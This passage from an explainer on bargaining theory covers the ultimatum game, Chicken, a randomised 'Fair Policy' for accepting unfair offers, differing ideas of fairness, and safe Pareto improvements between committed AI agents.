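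The same rule works badly if the overlap is large. When both sides demand d dollars, each gets 20 − 3d, which is $2 if they demand $6 and nothing if they demand $6.67. The author expects very intelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this, which assumes much of what the rule was supposed to provide.

### Accepting four dollars most of the time

Refusing every unfair offer loses money when the other player has made an honest mistake or has a slightly different idea of what is fair. A gentler policy is to accept unfair offers some of the time. This policy is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a division of the $10 and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

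Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer expects 5/6 × $6 = $5, exactly what a fair offer would have brought. So the responder accepts slightly less often than that. With a probability of 82%, the proposer expects $4.92 and the responder $3.28. The proposer would have done better to offer $5, but the responder still gets the $4 most of the time. The same calculation gives a limit for every other offer:

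| Offer to responder | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just under | Responder's expected take, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 |

The responder can set its probability of accepting a little further below the limit as the offer gets worse, so the more the proposer tries to keep, the less it can expect to get.

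The policy also does better than flat refusal against the mixed population of opponents in the ten-dollar game. When the agent sees a 9, it names 1 with probability just under 5/9 and otherwise names 5. It earns an average of about $0.56 from the fixed opponents, and the others still have no reason to ask for 9. Its overall average is about 0.56 × s + 5 × (1 − s), which is better than always giving way if s is below about 90%. Flat refusal is better than always giving way only if s is below 80%.

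In Chicken, suppose the drivers think it fair to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 3.5 to each. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the agent can swerve with probability just under 7/12, so that the other driver expects less than 6 × 7/12 = 3.5. They then crash more than 40% of the time. If a crash gave each driver −100 instead of 0, the agent could still keep the other driver's expected payoff below 3.5 by swerving about 97.6% of the time. But the agent would then average about −1.4, whereas always swerving would give it 1.

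This requires the agent to know the other player's payoffs, because it must calculate what the other expects to gain. The other player must also be able to predict that the agent will randomise in this way rather than give in. A CDT agent in the responder's position would always accept the $4 unless it had bound itself beforehand. A UDT agent can randomise without binding itself, provided that its prior links enough proposers' offers to its policy.

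DiGiovanni calls the general approach the Fair Policy and doubts that it solves the problem. One argument for the policy is that the other player will respond to it with a fair demand. But the agent doesn't adjust its demands to the other player's, to avoid being exploited, and the other player may do the same for the same reason. The other player may have decided that most agents will yield to a demand that nothing can change.

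Another argument is that sufficiently intelligent agents will all adopt the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni replies that agents may have to bargain before they are that intelligent, and that two agents can share a decision theory while modelling the problem differently. The best way to bargain also depends on the other agent, so agents with different histories may learn to bargain differently. DiGiovanni still expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more kinds of agents will accept them, but is not confident that this is enough.

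### Whose idea of fairness?

The Fair Policy depends most on the assumption that both players agree on what is fair. Suppose the responder thinks a fair division gives it $9 and the proposer $1. By the same rule, it accepts with probability just under 1/5 when the proposer keeps $5. The proposer expects less than $1 from any proposal that keeps more than $1, so its best choice is to offer the full $9. The rule prevents the proposer from exploiting the responder, but a responder with a greedy standard can use it to exploit the proposer, so the players now race to commit to a standard of fairness instead of a demand.

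When players divide money, an equal split is an obvious candidate for a fair outcome. The fair outcome is less obvious when they value different things, because utility scales have no common unit. Doubling all of a player's utilities changes none of its choices, so "equal gains" has no fixed meaning. Yudkowsky (2013) acknowledges this gap in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome, then asks what to do when the other player has a slightly different one.

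Yudkowsky proposes accepting an apparently unfair bargain only if the other player also does worse than under the fair one. Suppose Alice thinks $5 each is fair, while Bob thinks $6 for himself and $4 for Alice is fair, and they can agree to leave some of the money unclaimed. For every dollar Alice falls below $5, she requires Bob to fall 10 cents below $5. For every dollar Bob falls below $6, he requires Alice to fall 10 cents below $4. The best bargain acceptable to both gives Alice about $3.89 and Bob about $4.89. This wastes about $1.22, but neither player gains from having a standard of fairness that favours them. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

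A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested removing the penalties, so that each player gets what the other thinks it deserves. Alice would get $4 and Bob $5, which is better for both. But each player's standard would then have no effect on its own share, so Bob could lower Alice's share without reducing his own, out of spite or to threaten her. Even a tiny penalty would give him a reason not to.

Both versions require the two players to adopt the procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that is confident its opponent will back down. Such an AI may decline to take part, because a procedure that makes disagreement less harmful could encourage the opponent to ask for more. The opponent could promise not to ask for more, but would then have to prove what it would have demanded if the AI had declined.

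### Keeping the demands and limiting the damage

More recent work tries to do without agreement on what is fair. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) starts from the possibility that two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something, because neither can check the other's commitment before making its own. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the agents bargain that leaves them all better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, they might keep their demands but agree to honour the result of a simulated war, instead of fighting a real one, if bargaining fails.

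*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) shows that if players renegotiate after their demands clash, then under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each can guarantee itself at least what it would have got by giving in completely to the other's demand. If both demand $9, each gets at least $1 instead of nothing, and if both demand $6, each gets at least $4. They don't have to agree in advance on a particular division, but renegotiation can't guarantee them more than these minimums.

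A guarantee of this kind could also encourage greed. Normally a player who names 9 against a firm 5 gets nothing. With the guarantee it gets $5, the same as if it had named 5, so it loses nothing by trying for more. If both players reason this way, both name 9 and may end up with $1 each. A player will therefore want to know that its opponent would make the same demand whether or not the player takes part in the arrangement. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence.

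To check it, a player has to verify what the other would have done in a situation that didn't arise, and how to do this is an open question. The guarantee also rests on the assumption that the players commit independently. DiGiovanni reports that the main argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but hasn't yet checked what happens when one player commits first. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies players who can verify each other's commitments only after the event. In some cases it gives efficient methods for deciding whether a safe improvement exists, and in others it proves that the question is computationally hard.
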